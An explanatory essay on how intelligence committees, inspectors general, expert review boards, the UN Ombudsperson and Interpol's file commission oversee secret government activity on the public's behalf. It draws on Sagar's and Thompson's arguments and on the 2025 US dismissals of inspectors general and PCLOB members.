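# Proxy publicity: how committees, inspectors general, cleared auditors and the press oversee what the public cannot see

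## What it means for others to see on the public's behalf

Proxy publicity is an arrangement in which trusted overseers examine secret government conduct on the public's behalf and report what they can. Democracies use it chiefly for intelligence, military operations and covert police work, where telling the public would also tell the targets. There are four kinds of overseer. An intelligence committee is a group of legislators with special access to intelligence agencies' secrets. An inspector general (IG) audits and investigates an agency from within, and reports to its head and to the legislature. A cleared auditor is an outside person or group with confidential access to the organization they check. The press has no official access and relies on leaks, public records and people willing to talk.

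### Openness and its exceptions

Liberal thinkers have generally preferred officials to work in plain view, and overseers are a substitute for that. Officials who expect exposure have a reason to avoid what they could not defend, and voters who know what officials did can remove them. The English jurist Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) put great faith in publicity. In the line that opens Tyler's *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy*, he predicts that tyranny would vanish from the earth if people knew enough about it.

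Immanuel Kant went further and made publicity a test of justice. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. Taken literally, this test condemns too much, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) shows with the example of a police raid on the local mafia. Announcing the date would let the suspects escape, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. The same entry discusses officials who refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists because either answer would reveal the secret. They can still publish the rule under which they refuse. An act can therefore be secret while the rule that permits it is public, and most defenses of state secrecy rely on that distinction.

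Many cases resemble the raid. *Necessary but Illegitimate* (Mokrosinska, 2022) lists undercover officers inside criminal networks, currency devaluations, troop positions and intelligence sources. Intelligence agencies face the problem in most of what they do. The Aspin-Brown Commission, a US government review of intelligence after the Cold War, observed in *Accountability and Oversight* (1996), a chapter of its report, that the agencies cannot disclose their activities to the public without disclosing them to their targets.

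Officials can also claim that secrecy is necessary when it isn't. Erwin Griswold, as US solicitor general, told the Supreme Court in 1971 that publishing the Pentagon Papers, a leaked history of the Vietnam War, would gravely harm national security. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any trace of such a threat, and that the people who classify documents worry mainly about embarrassment. Shafer (2014), in *Live and Let Leak*, uses the episode to argue that officials' forecasts of harm deserve little trust. One recantation doesn't establish how often such forecasts are wrong, but it does show why the public might want someone other than the official to check them.

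### Who is allowed to look

Governments control access to secrets through classification, clearances and compartments. Classification officially marks information as secret because its release could harm national security; the traditional US levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A clearance is official permission to see classified information, usually limited to what the holder's task requires. A compartment is a restricted category of information that people need separate permission to see, even if they have the right level of clearance.

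Compartments are the device that outsiders most often overlook. Many of the people who built the first atomic bomb did not know what they were building. The US Army and the FBI did not tell President Truman about the Venona decryptions, intercepted messages that revealed Soviet spying, because they thought his White House leaked. An overseer with a Top Secret clearance may therefore be unaware that an important program exists, and so not know to ask about it.

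The system is also very large. Shafer reports that in the early 2010s about 1.4 million people held top-secret clearances, 483,000 of them contractors, and that officials made more than 95 million "derivative" classification decisions in the 2012 fiscal year, each marking a new document secret because it repeated something already secret. The branch under scrutiny, the executive, also writes the rules, so it largely decides what counts as a secret and who may see it. *Secrets and Leaks*, Manosevitz's 2014 book review in the CIA's own journal, mentions the 1951 order in which Truman set minimum standards for classification; later versions have replaced it.

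### The chain from agency to public

In proxy publicity, an overseer sees some of what an agency did, and the public hears a shortened account. The Aspin-Brown Commission wrote that the U.S. Congress's two intelligence committees oversee the agencies while "serving as surrogates for their respective bodies and for the public as well." The committees and the inspectors general normally work in private and disclose only what will not expose the activity they oversee.

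"Surrogate" is a strong word, since a surrogate is meant to do what the one it represents would do. The commission believed that Americans were content to rely on such bodies for matters that could not be made public, though it cited no poll or other evidence. It also asked the committees to defend the agencies in public against unfair attacks, saying that the agencies "cannot credibly defend themselves." The request is understandable, but it means that when a committee reassures the public, citizens cannot easily tell whether it is reporting a finding or doing the agency a favor.

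Overseers may not see what matters, or may see it and be unable to tell the public. Posner gives an example of the second problem in *Before You Reboot the NSA, Think About This*. A few members of Congress knew about the torture of detainees under President George W. Bush, and about the National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance that former contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. They could object privately, but the executive could ignore them. Going public would probably have broken the law, and they had reason to fear that the briefings would stop, so the public was little better off than if no one in Congress had known.

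### Sagar's dilemma

The political theorist Rahul Sagar thinks failures of this sort are built into the arrangement. *Secrets and Leaks* (Sagar 2013) begins with two claims that few people dispute: national security needs secrecy, and secrecy can hide wrongdoing. To find out whether secrecy is protecting security or hiding wrongdoing in a given case, someone has to examine the secret material, and the executive has it.

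Judges could demand to see the secret material, but they tend to accept the agency's account without testing it. The Claremont Review of Books, in its review of Sagar's book, cites a 1980 case in which the activist Morton Halperin asked the CIA for the names and fees of private lawyers it had hired. The agency replied that a trained analyst could work out the size and nature of a covert operation from the legal bill. That is a stretch, but Judge Malcolm Wilkey ruled for the CIA, reasoning that a court without expertise must give agency statements "substantial weight." Sagar does not blame judges for this, because he thinks they are badly placed to estimate the harm that a disclosure would do.

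Legislators have a better claim to ask, but they too depend on the executive for information. Manosevitz reports Sagar's view that Congress investigates well once a leak or a whistleblower has exposed something, but is poorly placed to find it first.

Suppose a reform let a small group of legislators see everything. Sagar argues that they would then become objects of suspicion themselves, because their own conduct would be "shielded from public view." Citizens would have no way to tell whether the overseers were behaving properly, which is the same problem they had with the agency.

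Adding another overseer may not help. *Rahul Sagar's "Secrets and Leaks"* (2013), a short web piece about page 99 of the book, considers a court or expert panel that would settle disputes between the president and Congress over access to secrets. This "secrecy regulator" would need to know whether the president was hiding a crime or keeping delicate diplomacy from a legislator who might disclose it, and people outside policymaking seldom know that. It would also have to weigh costs that nobody can measure objectively, so a judge who prizes public participation would decide differently from one who prizes security. Because its rulings would matter politically, political forces would try to make it serve their interests. If it heard cases in secret, with only one side present, outsiders could not tell whether those forces had succeeded.

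Sagar wrote that passage before Snowden's disclosures, and he thinks what followed confirmed it. It turned out that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's requests in secret, had approved the surveillance, and critics promptly began attacking the court. Their reaction is decent evidence that secret overseers lose public confidence, but weaker evidence that they deserve to lose it.

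*Congressional Hearing* (Bruno, 2014), a Harvard teaching exercise built on Sagar's book, sets out Sagar's three tests for a check on secrecy: it should be effective against abuse, credible as an independent check, and legitimate as an exercise of public power. Courts and committees are legitimate but do badly on the other two tests. Leaks to the press do better on those, but they break the law and leave the decision to people no voter chose. Sagar concludes that the public has to tolerate leaks and treat them skeptically. Shafer, a journalist, sees no pressing dilemma because he thinks the First Amendment already puts press freedom above secrecy laws. His argument, if accepted, resolves the question of legitimacy but does not provide a check on secrets that nobody leaks.

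The dilemma's claim that the public cannot watch the overseer is hard to fault, but its conclusion that the public therefore cannot trust the overseer is less secure. Citizens can learn who appointed an overseer and whether an agency refused it records. When files open years later, they can also learn whether its reassurances were true. Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, also collects some institutional repairs, including seats for opposition parties and several stages of review, so that each set of overseers expects another to see its work. Mokrosinska also suggests giving the task to independent experts if party politics gets in the way, but cites for this idea page 99 of Sagar's book, where Sagar begins to argue against it.

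These repairs reduce the suspicion but don't remove it. The Aspin-Brown Commission reported that by most accounts the committees were rigorous and properly skeptical, but admitted that oversight had sometimes broken down, as in the Iran-contra affair of the 1980s. A reader in 1996 had little way to check that verdict, which is roughly Sagar's complaint.

### Thompson's answer: keep the secrets, publish the rules

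In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson asks what could make secrecy acceptable to the people it shuts out, whereas Sagar asks who could catch an abuse of it. Thompson argues that some democratic policies cannot work in the open, but that citizens cannot authorize what they know nothing about or hold officials to account for it.

Thompson's solution, which Mokrosinska sets out in detail, is "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy." Officials may keep the content of a policy secret if they disclose that they are keeping secrets in this area, their general reasons for doing so, and the process by which they adopt and pursue secret policies. Citizens can then accept or reject the rules for keeping secrets without seeing the secrets. In earlier work with Amy Gutmann, Thompson had put the requirement more strongly. Necessity alone does not justify secrecy,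 because the public must be able to debate whether secrecy is necessary and in what form.

The standard rules out what theorists call deep secrets, such as the atomic bomb project, whose existence the public does not suspect. It can allow shallow secrets, such as intelligence services' surveillance of terrorism suspects, where people know that something is secret but not what it is.

The NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records fails Thompson's test even though its overseers approved it. Shafer writes that the president, the responsible members of Congress and the surveillance court had all sanctioned the collection. But the government had interpreted the law in secret, so people who read the statute could not have known, or debated, what it permitted. When the debate came, the country was split. Nearly half of the House voted to defund some of the activities, and a White House review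 panel found no case in which the phone records had clearly changed an outcome.

Thompson concedes that a judgment about a general policy often misses whatever is controversial in a particular use of it. People may readily agree that spies should protect their sources and still be appalled by what one source was paid to do. Mokrosinska makes a more basic objection. Necessity cannot authorize secrecy, even after public debate, because nobody can fix in advance what will count as necessary, and each new threat becomes an argument for lowering the standard. Mokrosinska's example is the British government's veto on releasing Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war, a power reserved for "exceptional" cases. The UK's Information Commissioner remarked that the most significant minutes would by definition always be exceptional. *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), Mokrosinska's post on the Blog of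 the APA, restates the argument and allows that a community may look back on a secret measure without regret, though this does not authorize the measure in advance.

This objection may not defeat Thompson, since every legal standard needs interpreting and most survive it, but it is a sound practical warning. Published rules for secrecy will be stretched unless someone who can see the cases notices, and public debate cannot do that. So Thompson's scheme needs an overseer. Sagar's suspicious public also needs something like Thompson's publicity applied to that overseer, with open rules about who it is, what it may see and how it reaches its findings.

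### Five conditions

Put together, the two arguments suggest five conditions that an overseer has to meet before the public has good reason to believe it.

An overseer acting for the public must be independent of the agency and its political superiors, who should not be able to choose it, punish it or cut its resources at will. *Accountability and Oversight* records that in 1996 the CIA was the only intelligence agency with an internal inspector general whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. At each of the other agencies, its head chose the person who would investigate it.

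A proxy needs access that does not depend on goodwill. US law required the president to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" but, the commission noted, did not define what agencies had to report. FAS's *Secrecy vs Congressional Oversight*, a comment on a 2006 hearing at which the attorney general evaded basic questions, calls secrecy toward Congress subversive. The word is fair, because Congress can oversee what is kept from the public only if it is not kept from Congress too.

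A proxy needs competence, or it will accept claims because it cannot test them, as Judge Wilkey did. Competence can conflict with independence. Congress limited how long members could sit on the intelligence committees, partly to keep the agencies from co-opting them, but witnesses told the commission that members were leaving just as they had begun to master the subject.

An overseer that may not reveal details should still be able to say publicly that it objected or that an agency turned it away. The legislators in Posner's account could not safely do either.

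Last, the overseer has to be answerable for its own work, which is the condition at issue in Sagar's dilemma. Later declassification is one way to hold it to account. Mokrosinska points out that declassification does little to remedy the original wrong because it comes too late. The delay matters less when judging an overseer, since a committee or an inspector general's office usually outlasts the program it vouched for, and people can compare what it told them then with what the files show.

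## Choosing who will look: committees, inspectors, auditors and reviewers

No existing overseer meets all five conditions, so choosing one means deciding which weakness to accept. Legislators can speak for voters but have little time for oversight. An inspector general knows the agency from the inside but works under its head. Expert boards have time and skill, but most can only recommend. The table compares ten official overseers. Those in the last two rows review lists that many states share and hear complaints from people on those lists.

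| Overseer | Who appoints it | What it may demand | Can it stop an action? | Whom it tells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US House and Senate intelligence committees | Party leaders in each chamber | Information on all intelligence activities | No, though Congress can cut off money | Their chambers; the public in part |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Parliament, from the prime minister's nominees | Agency information, unless a minister withholds it | No | The prime minister, then Parliament |
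| US inspectors general | The president and Senate at larger agencies, the agency head at others | The agency's own records | No | The agency head and Congress |
| PCLOB (US) | The president and Senate | Federal agencies' counterterrorism records | No | The president and Congress; the public where possible |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | The prime minister, on the advice of senior judges and a minister | Whatever the work requires from agencies and police | Yes, by refusing a warrant | The prime minister, who puts an annual report before Parliament |
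| NSIRA (Canada) | The cabinet, after consulting party leaders | Anything a department holds except cabinet confidences | No | Ministers; Parliament and the public once a year |
| TIB (Netherlands) | The government, from parliament's nominees | What it needs to judge a minister's permission | Yes, by finding the permission unlawful | The minister; the public once a year |
| CTIVD (Netherlands) | The government, from parliament's nominees | Direct access to the services' files and systems | In complaints and some cyber operations | Ministers, parliament and the public |
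| UN Ombudsperson | The UN secretary-general | Nothing; states answer if they choose | Not alone, but advice to remove a name usually takes effect | The sanctions committee and the person listed |
| Interpol's file commission | Interpol's member countries, by vote | Everything in Interpol's files; states may withhold the rest | Yes, by ordering deletion | The person and the country concerned; the public once a year |

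### Committees of legislators

Until the 1970s, subcommittees of the two armed services committees were supposed to oversee the CIA but hardly did. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* quotes a description of their attitude as "benign neglect" and adds that many people thought they were too close to the agencies to be objective. In 1974, the press reported that the agencies had been spying on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. Each chamber set up an inquiry the following year, the Senate's under Frank Church and the House's under Otis Pike.

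Church's committee published reports on assassination plots, mail opening and the FBI's harassment of Martin Luther King. Pike's committee fought the White House over documents, and in January 1976 the House voted not to release the committee's report until the president had cleared it. Someone leaked it, and the *Village Voice* printed it. The two inquiries examined much the same agencies at the same time, so legal powers alone probably don't explain why only one could publish its findings.

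The Senate made its committee permanent in 1976 and the House followed in 1977. Their right to information grew in steps. The Hughes-Ryan amendment of 1974 barred spending on covert action unless the president formally found it important to national security and told Congress. In 1978 President Carter ordered the agencies to keep the two committees "fully and currently informed," and the intelligence act for fiscal year 1981 made the order law. Agencies must report significant activities they are still planning, as well as illegal acts and serious failures. The statute expressly allows an agency to begin an operation without the committees' approval. For the most sensitive covert actions, the president may tell only the Gang of Eight.

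Critics have called this system "dysfunctional" ever since the 9/11 Commission used the word in its 2004 report. Halchin and Kaiser (2012), in *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, found that outside groups were still using it in 2010 and 2011. One reason for the criticism is that each committee has exclusive legislative authority over only the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence, and shares authority over the other agencies with committees on defense, foreign affairs, justice and spending. The Senate acted on part of the commission's advice in 2004 by abolishing the eight-year limit on committee service, which witnesses had complained about in the 1990s, and fixing the membership at eight from the majority party and seven from the minority.

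The commission feared that weak oversight would leave Americans less safe, but the Congressional Research Service notes that members of Congress disagree about what oversight is for. Some want to improve the agencies' performance, while others want to restrain the president or the agencies. A committee could succeed in improving performance and still miss an abuse.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has less formal power. When it began in 1994, the prime minister chose its members and received its reports. A 2013 law made it a committee of Parliament, with nine members whom the prime minister nominates and Parliament appoints. A minister can still withhold information from it, and it normally examines operations only once they are over. But the members elect their own chair. In 2020 they chose Julian Lewis over the candidate the government was widely understood to prefer, and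 the Conservative Party promptly expelled him from its parliamentary group. The government evidently can't count on controlling the members, at least when some of them have little left to gain from promotion.

### Inspectors general

The Inspector General Act of 1978 put inspectors general in twelve US departments and agencies. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. By law, the president must choose them for integrity and ability, regardless of party. They may read all their agency's records and subpoena documents from outsiders. The agency's head supervises them but in most agencies may not block an investigation. When an inspector reports an especially serious problem, the head must send the report to Congress within seven days.

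The 1978 Act left out the CIA, whose director continued to choose its inspector. Congress changed that in 1989 because the Iran-contra affair had convinced it that the agency was not inclined to police itself. The CIA's inspector now needs Senate confirmation and must keep the intelligence committees informed of significant problems. The director may halt an inquiry to protect vital national security interests but must explain the decision to those committees within seven days. This is a sensible compromise, because some secrets may require such a power and the committees will know when the director uses it.

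Other agencies followed slowly. According to Halchin and Kaiser, the intelligence act for fiscal year 2010 created an inspector general for the whole intelligence community and one in each of four Defense Department agencies. At first, the heads of those four agencies chose their own inspectors. In 2014 Congress required the president to appoint, and the Senate to confirm, the inspectors at two of them, the NSA and the agency that runs spy satellites.

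Inspectors get closer to the facts than any committee because they have investigators inside the agency, but they have difficulty making those facts public. In May 2004 the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, completed a highly critical review of the agency's detention and interrogation program. A substantial part of it became public only in August 2009, after a lawsuit.

### Standing expert bodies

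The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has five members who serve six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Congress created it on the 9/11 Commission's recommendation, first inside the president's office, and made it an independent agency in 2007. It can read counterterrorism records at any federal agency and publishes what it can, but nobody has to follow its advice. It also stops working when too few members remain, as happened in January 2025 after President Trump removed three of them.

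Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), created in 2019, has an unusually broad mandate. Earlier Canadian reviewers each oversaw one agency and could not follow a case into another. NSIRA can follow a case into any department with a national security role, and the department can withhold only cabinet confidences, the records of ministers' collective deliberations. This makes NSIRA a good model where several agencies handle the same data, although its findings are not binding.

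Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner can make binding decisions about surveillance. The commissioner leads a team of judicial commissioners, and all of them are current or former senior judges. Under a system called the double lock, a minister signs a warrant, such as one for intercepting someone's calls, and a judicial commissioner must approve it before it takes effect. In an emergency the agency may start at once, but a commissioner must decide within three working days whether to approve the warrant and can end the surveillance. The same office later inspects how agencies used their powers.

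The Dutch divide oversight of intelligence operations between two bodies. The Investigatory Powers Commission (TIB) has three members, at least two of them experienced judges. It decides whether a minister's permission for an intrusive operation is lawful, and the permission lapses if it is not. The Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) reviews what the services then did.

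### Approval before, review after

Prior approval can prevent harms that later review cannot undo, such as an agency reading a lawyer's correspondence. An agency that has to apply to a judge may also drop its weakest requests before anyone sees them. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights found these reasons strong enough to require independent authorization at the outset for bulk interception, the collection of communications on a large scale. It also required supervision and later review.

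Whoever approves an operation sees only a forecast of it, written by the people who want to carry it out. A later reviewer can compare the forecast with the logs, pick cases at random and notice patterns that no single application would show. For example, the surveillance court repeatedly approved the NSA's phone-records program from 2006, but in January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded, by three votes to two, that the law did not authorize it. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the court, since the board was writing after Snowden's disclosures and had heard from the program's critics, while the court had heard only from the government. Still, a reviewer can seek out critics, which a judge handling many urgent applications usually can't do.

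Technical operations make prior approval harder still. Hackers working for a foreign state move between servers, so an agency pursuing them cannot list every target in advance. A temporary Dutch law that took effect in 2024 therefore moved some checks on such operations from the TIB to the CTIVD, which monitors operations as they run and can order them to stop. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical member, had resigned in 2022 over the plan because it would weaken prior approval. His worry is reasonable, because stopping an operation that is already producing intelligence takes more nerve than refusing permission for it.

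Any power that intrudes on particular people is probably best overseen through both prior approval and later review, done by separate bodies. Britain's commissioner inspects operations that the same office approved, and so has some reason not to find that the approval was a mistake. If there is only enough money for one overseer, prior approval is better suited to a small number of grave decisions and later review to a large number of routine ones.

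### The UN Ombudsperson

The UN Security Council keeps a list of people and groups it associates with Al-Qaida or Islamic State. Every country must freeze their assets and refuse them entry. A committee of the Council's fifteen members decides who goes on the list, often on intelligence that those listed never see. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU's measures against one listed man, Yassin Kadi, because he had had no fair chance to answer. The Council created an Ombudsperson for the list the next year.

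The case of Lionel Dumont, a Frenchman, shows the steps. The Ombudsperson sent Dumont's petition to the committee on December 28, 2023, and spent six months gathering information from governments. Four months of dialogue followed. In this phase, the Ombudsperson puts the allegations to the petitioner, usually in person, and takes the answers back to the states. The Ombudsperson wrote a report and presented it to the committee on December 23, 2024. The committee removed Dumont from the list on February 21, 2025, and he received a redacted copy of the report in March.

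The sixty days between the presentation and the removal are the most important part of the design. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the listing ends after sixty days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep it or one of them refers the matter to the Council. A single hostile state therefore cannot keep the listing just by objecting. In the office's first ten years, neither the committee nor the Council overturned a recommendation to remove a listing. Refusals are quicker. In the three most recent as of March 2025, the committee decided on the day it heard the report.

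The Ombudsperson cannot compel a state to produce anything. By 2025 the office had 22 standing arrangements with governments for access to classified information, plus one for a single case. *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024) shows that states cooperate unevenly. In the two cases that closed during the six months it covers, seven states did not answer. Some of the states that had originally proposed the listings sent detailed information, while others sent little more than an opinion. One government announced that it would prevent the Ombudsperson from meeting a petitioner on its soil, so the two had to talk by video (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2021).

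This would be fatal in a court that presumed the listing correct, but the Ombudsperson asks whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today, and considers only information gathered during the review. Once the petitioner gives an explanation, states that want to keep the name on the list have to answer it. A state may keep its evidence secret even from the Ombudsperson, but that evidence then does not count, so the rule largely serves the purpose of a subpoena by giving states a reason to disclose what they have.

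The committee had decided 105 cases that went through the whole process by late March 2025, granting 72 and refusing 33, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). Petitioners won 65 of the first 88 cases but only 7 of the next 17. The weakest listings may have been challenged first, or states may have learned to defend the rest better. Outsiders can't tell, because the reports are confidential and the office never names petitioners who lose. Richard Malanjum, the former Malaysian chief justice who was then Ombudsperson, suggested publishing redacted reports on people the committee had removed from the list, but worried that states would share less information if they expected publication.

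The office is also fragile. Malanjum worked on a consultant's contract that depended on each budget. A shortage of travel money delayed one petitioner's interview and added two months to the case. Malanjum resigned in March 2025, effective in October. The current mandate runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

### Interpol's file commission

Interpol, which links the police forces of its member countries, circulates red notices, which are requests to find a person and arrest them pending extradition. Its rules forbid it to act in political, military, religious or racial matters, but some governments still use it to pursue dissidents. Interpol's staff check red notices before sending them out, and the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files reviews the data afterwards if someone complains.

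Suppose an exiled politician is stopped at an airport and suspects a red notice. She can ask the commission what data Interpol holds on her and request that it be corrected or deleted. The commission's Requests Chamber, which handles individual cases, can read everything in Interpol's files. It also questions the police bureau of the country that wants her. That country may object to her seeing its answers, on grounds such as national security or an ongoing investigation. If it gives no reason, the chamber still may not show her the material, but may count the lack of a reason against the country. Under its statute, the chamber should decide a deletion request within nine months of accepting it. Interpol must obey the decision, and either side can reopen it only with new facts. Even if Interpol deletes the data, the warrant in her home country remains in force.

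The commission considered five requests at its 1986 session and received a record 2,586 admissible ones in 2024, according to Estlund Law's *Lyon, France*. Only 40 percent of the data it examined in 2024 complied with Interpol's rules, up from 32 percent in 2023 and 26 percent in 2022, according to Grossman Young & Hammond's *Breaking Down the Latest News from INTERPOL’s CCF*, a law firm's summary of the commission's annual reports. People with good grounds are more likely to complain, so these figures don't show that most of Interpol's data breaks the rules. The rise in compliance may also reflect a growing number of weak requests rather than better data. Still, the commission is plainly not deferring to the police, since it rejects more than half of the data it examines.

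INTERPOL's commission is slow and too close to governments. The Grossman Young & Hammond summary describes serious delays caused by resources that have not kept up with the commission's cases. *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026), by the European Criminal Bar Association, which represents defense lawyers, lists delay, disclosure and effective remedies among the continuing problems. INTERPOL's *Call for contributions from Civil Society* (2026) describes the commission as independent, while its chair, Teresa McHenry, told member states in a 2025 speech with Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara that it was "an integral part of INTERPOL." Both descriptions are accurate. Member countries nominate the candidates and elect all seven members, so governments whose notices the commission deletes have a vote on who sits on it. INTERPOL (2026) announced that the next election was due at the assembly that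 ended on December 3, 2026. Member countries can also change the commission's statute, as they did in November 2025, according to *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026).

### Who should oversee a shared watchlist?

Suppose six friendly states share a list of terrorism suspects. Each state can add names, and border officers in all six consult the list. A traveler listed by country A misses a flight in country B and complains there, but the file is in country A.

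None of the national overseers can handle this alone. B's legislators and inspector general can question B's border police, but the police know only that the name came from A. The Dutch CTIVD met this problem in 2018, when it reviewed a database of suspected jihadists that about thirty European security services shared and the Dutch service hosted. It could examine what the Dutch service did with the data but had no authority over what the others put in. That year it joined reviewers from Belgium, Denmark, Norway and Switzerland in warning that the services were sharing data across borders while each reviewer could oversee only its own country's services.

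The better choice is a joint panel of judges with its own technical staff, and most of its design can come from the two international reviewers. Like Interpol's commission, it should have direct access to the database and the power to order deletion. It should also adopt the UN office's rule that an entry is deleted if the listing state does not support it by a fixed date. Judges suit the work better than legislators because the panel will mostly be weighing evidence about individuals, and because six parliaments would struggle to share one committee. Each state could nominate one judge through the body that appoints its senior judges, and that judge should not hear cases that the state began.

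The panel should check randomly chosen entries as well as respond to complaints, because people on a secret watchlist may not know they are listed. Malanjum thought that the UN office had few petitioners partly because listed people did not know the office existed. Approving every name beforehand would be too slow for a list that has to work the same day, but the software can reject any entry without a stated reason and an expiry date.

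States will object that their evidence is too sensitive to send to a foreign panel. One answer is to let the listing state's own reviewer, a body like NSIRA or the CTIVD, read the file at home and certify to the panel what the evidence supports. The panel would then be relying on the reviewer's word, so it should be able to send one of its judges to read a sample of the certified files where they are kept.

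Governments might also respond to a strict panel by keeping doubtful names off the joint list and sharing them privately, where the panel has no authority. The agreement that creates the list should therefore forbid border officers from acting on privately shared names, and each country's own reviewer would have to check that the officers comply.

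## Protecting the overseer's post, staff and budget

A government can disable an overseer without repealing any of its powers. It can dismiss the person in charge, put a loyalist in the post, or withhold the staff and money needed for the work. American law has safeguards against each of these, and President Trump's second administration has tested nearly all of them since January 2025.

### What the law required before 2025

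Presidents have always been free to remove the inspectors general they appoint. The 1978 Act required only that they tell Congress why, and in 1981 Ronald Reagan dismissed every inspector then in office. In 2008 Congress began requiring written reasons thirty days in advance, which gave members time to object, but the reasons could be vague. Barack Obama removed one inspector in 2009 after telling Congress that he no longer had full confidence in him. In 2020 Donald Trump gave much the same reason for removing Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, who had handled the whistleblower complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump also put Atkinson on leave immediately, which kept him from working during the thirty-day notice period.

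A 2022 law dealt with both problems. The president must now give Congress detailed, case-specific reasons for dismissing an inspector general. During the thirty-day notice period, the president may put the inspector on leave only after finding that the inspector's presence is a threat, for example to colleagues or to evidence. The reasons don't have to be good, and Congress cannot veto the dismissal. The law makes a dismissal slow and embarrassing, but it won't deter a president who doesn't mind the embarrassment.

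The same law limits who may fill a vacancy. When Trump removed the State Department's inspector general in 2020, a political appointee who ran another office in the department took over. Now the deputy normally steps in, and a president who wants someone else must choose a senior official from an inspector general's office. Whoever takes over must send Congress a list of open investigations, which makes it harder to drop one quietly.

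These rules cannot keep out a partisan whom the Senate is willing to confirm. In 2025 Trump nominated Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, as the Labor Department's inspector general, and the Senate confirmed him. *Oversight diminished* (2026), a study by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the civil service, reports that the administration also placed appointees without Senate confirmation inside inspector general offices, which it calls unprecedented.

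Disclosure is the main protection for an inspector general's budget. Since 2008 the president's budget has had to show how much each inspector general requested, and an inspector general who thinks the president's figure would seriously hamper the office can tell Congress so. These rules don't govern what the executive does with the money after Congress has granted it.

### Dismissals, lawsuits and a lost quorum

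On the evening of January 24, 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general in short emails that cited changing priorities. It gave Congress neither thirty days' notice nor case-specific reasons. Counts differ, and POGO, a group that campaigns against government abuses, gives 18 in *The Administration's Latest Attack on Oversight*. Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025) reports that Trump had fired or replaced more than 20 by November. The Partnership counts 11 out of 13 in the Cabinet departments.

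Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes, of the federal district court in Washington, found that the president had plainly broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them. She reasoned that Trump could then give the proper notice and remove them again thirty days later, so they had not suffered the irreparable harm that reinstatement requires. This may well be legally correct, but it leaves the notice rule with little force, because the president ignored it and the inspectors were still out of their jobs after the court ruled against him eight months later.

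PCLOB lost most of its members in the same week. Trump removed three Democrats, including two he had nominated in 2018, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. LeBlanc and Felten sued, but the third, Sharon Bradford Franklin, did not join them, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The removals left one Republican on a board that needs three members for a quorum. Without a quorum, the board cannot vote to adopt findings, though it did issue a surveillance report in 2026.

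In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the dismissals of LeBlanc and Felten were void. The board's statute does not expressly limit removal, but Walton thought its purpose implied a limit. Unrestricted removal, he wrote in a passage quoted by the news site The Record, would make members "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee. The law's history gives this reading some support. Under the original 2004 statute, members served at the president's pleasure, but Congress dropped that phrase when it made the board independent in 2007.

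On July 1 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended Walton's ruling. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), it reasoned that Congress must use very clear language to limit removal. Courts had occasionally inferred a limit, but only for bodies that decide cases, whereas PCLOB analyzes and advises. LeBlanc and Felten objected that their removal left the board unable to do its job. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about two other boards and had still kept the dismissed members out while their cases continued.

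The appeal then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*. It was apparently still pending in November 2026, when James (2026) argued for the board's side in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. Whoever wins, a legislature that wants to protect its overseer should write the protection into the statute rather than leave judges to infer it.

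### Withholding the money

The inspectors general share a coordinating body, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE). It trains their staff, hosts many of their websites and handles complaints against inspectors themselves. Little of its funding comes directly from Congress. CIGIE's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* put the council's needs at $22.5 million and requested $1.85 million of that from Congress. The rest was to come from the 72 member offices and tuition fees.

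This did not protect the council. Federal agencies generally cannot spend money until the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) apportions it, that is, decides how much they may use and when. On September 26, 2025, OMB told the council that it would apportion nothing for the year beginning in October. The council already had money in an account that never expires, according to Agri-Pulse's *Federal inspector general websites go dark as watchdog agency loses funds*, but could not spend it. Garcia and Raskin (2025), two senior House Democrats, wrote to OMB that it was withholding at least $28 million and that dozens of inspectors' websites were offline.

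MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council* reports an OMB spokesperson's claim that inspectors general had become corrupt and partisan and had in some cases lied to the public. If some had, closing the council was an odd response, because the council investigates inspectors general. Collins and Grassley (2025), two Republican senators who had championed the law that created the council, urged OMB to reverse its decision. In November OMB released nearly $4.3 million, about 15 percent of what Garcia and Raskin said it was withholding, to keep the council running until January 30, 2026. Pressure from Congress evidently helped, but it secured only a few months of funding and no rule against withholding the money again.

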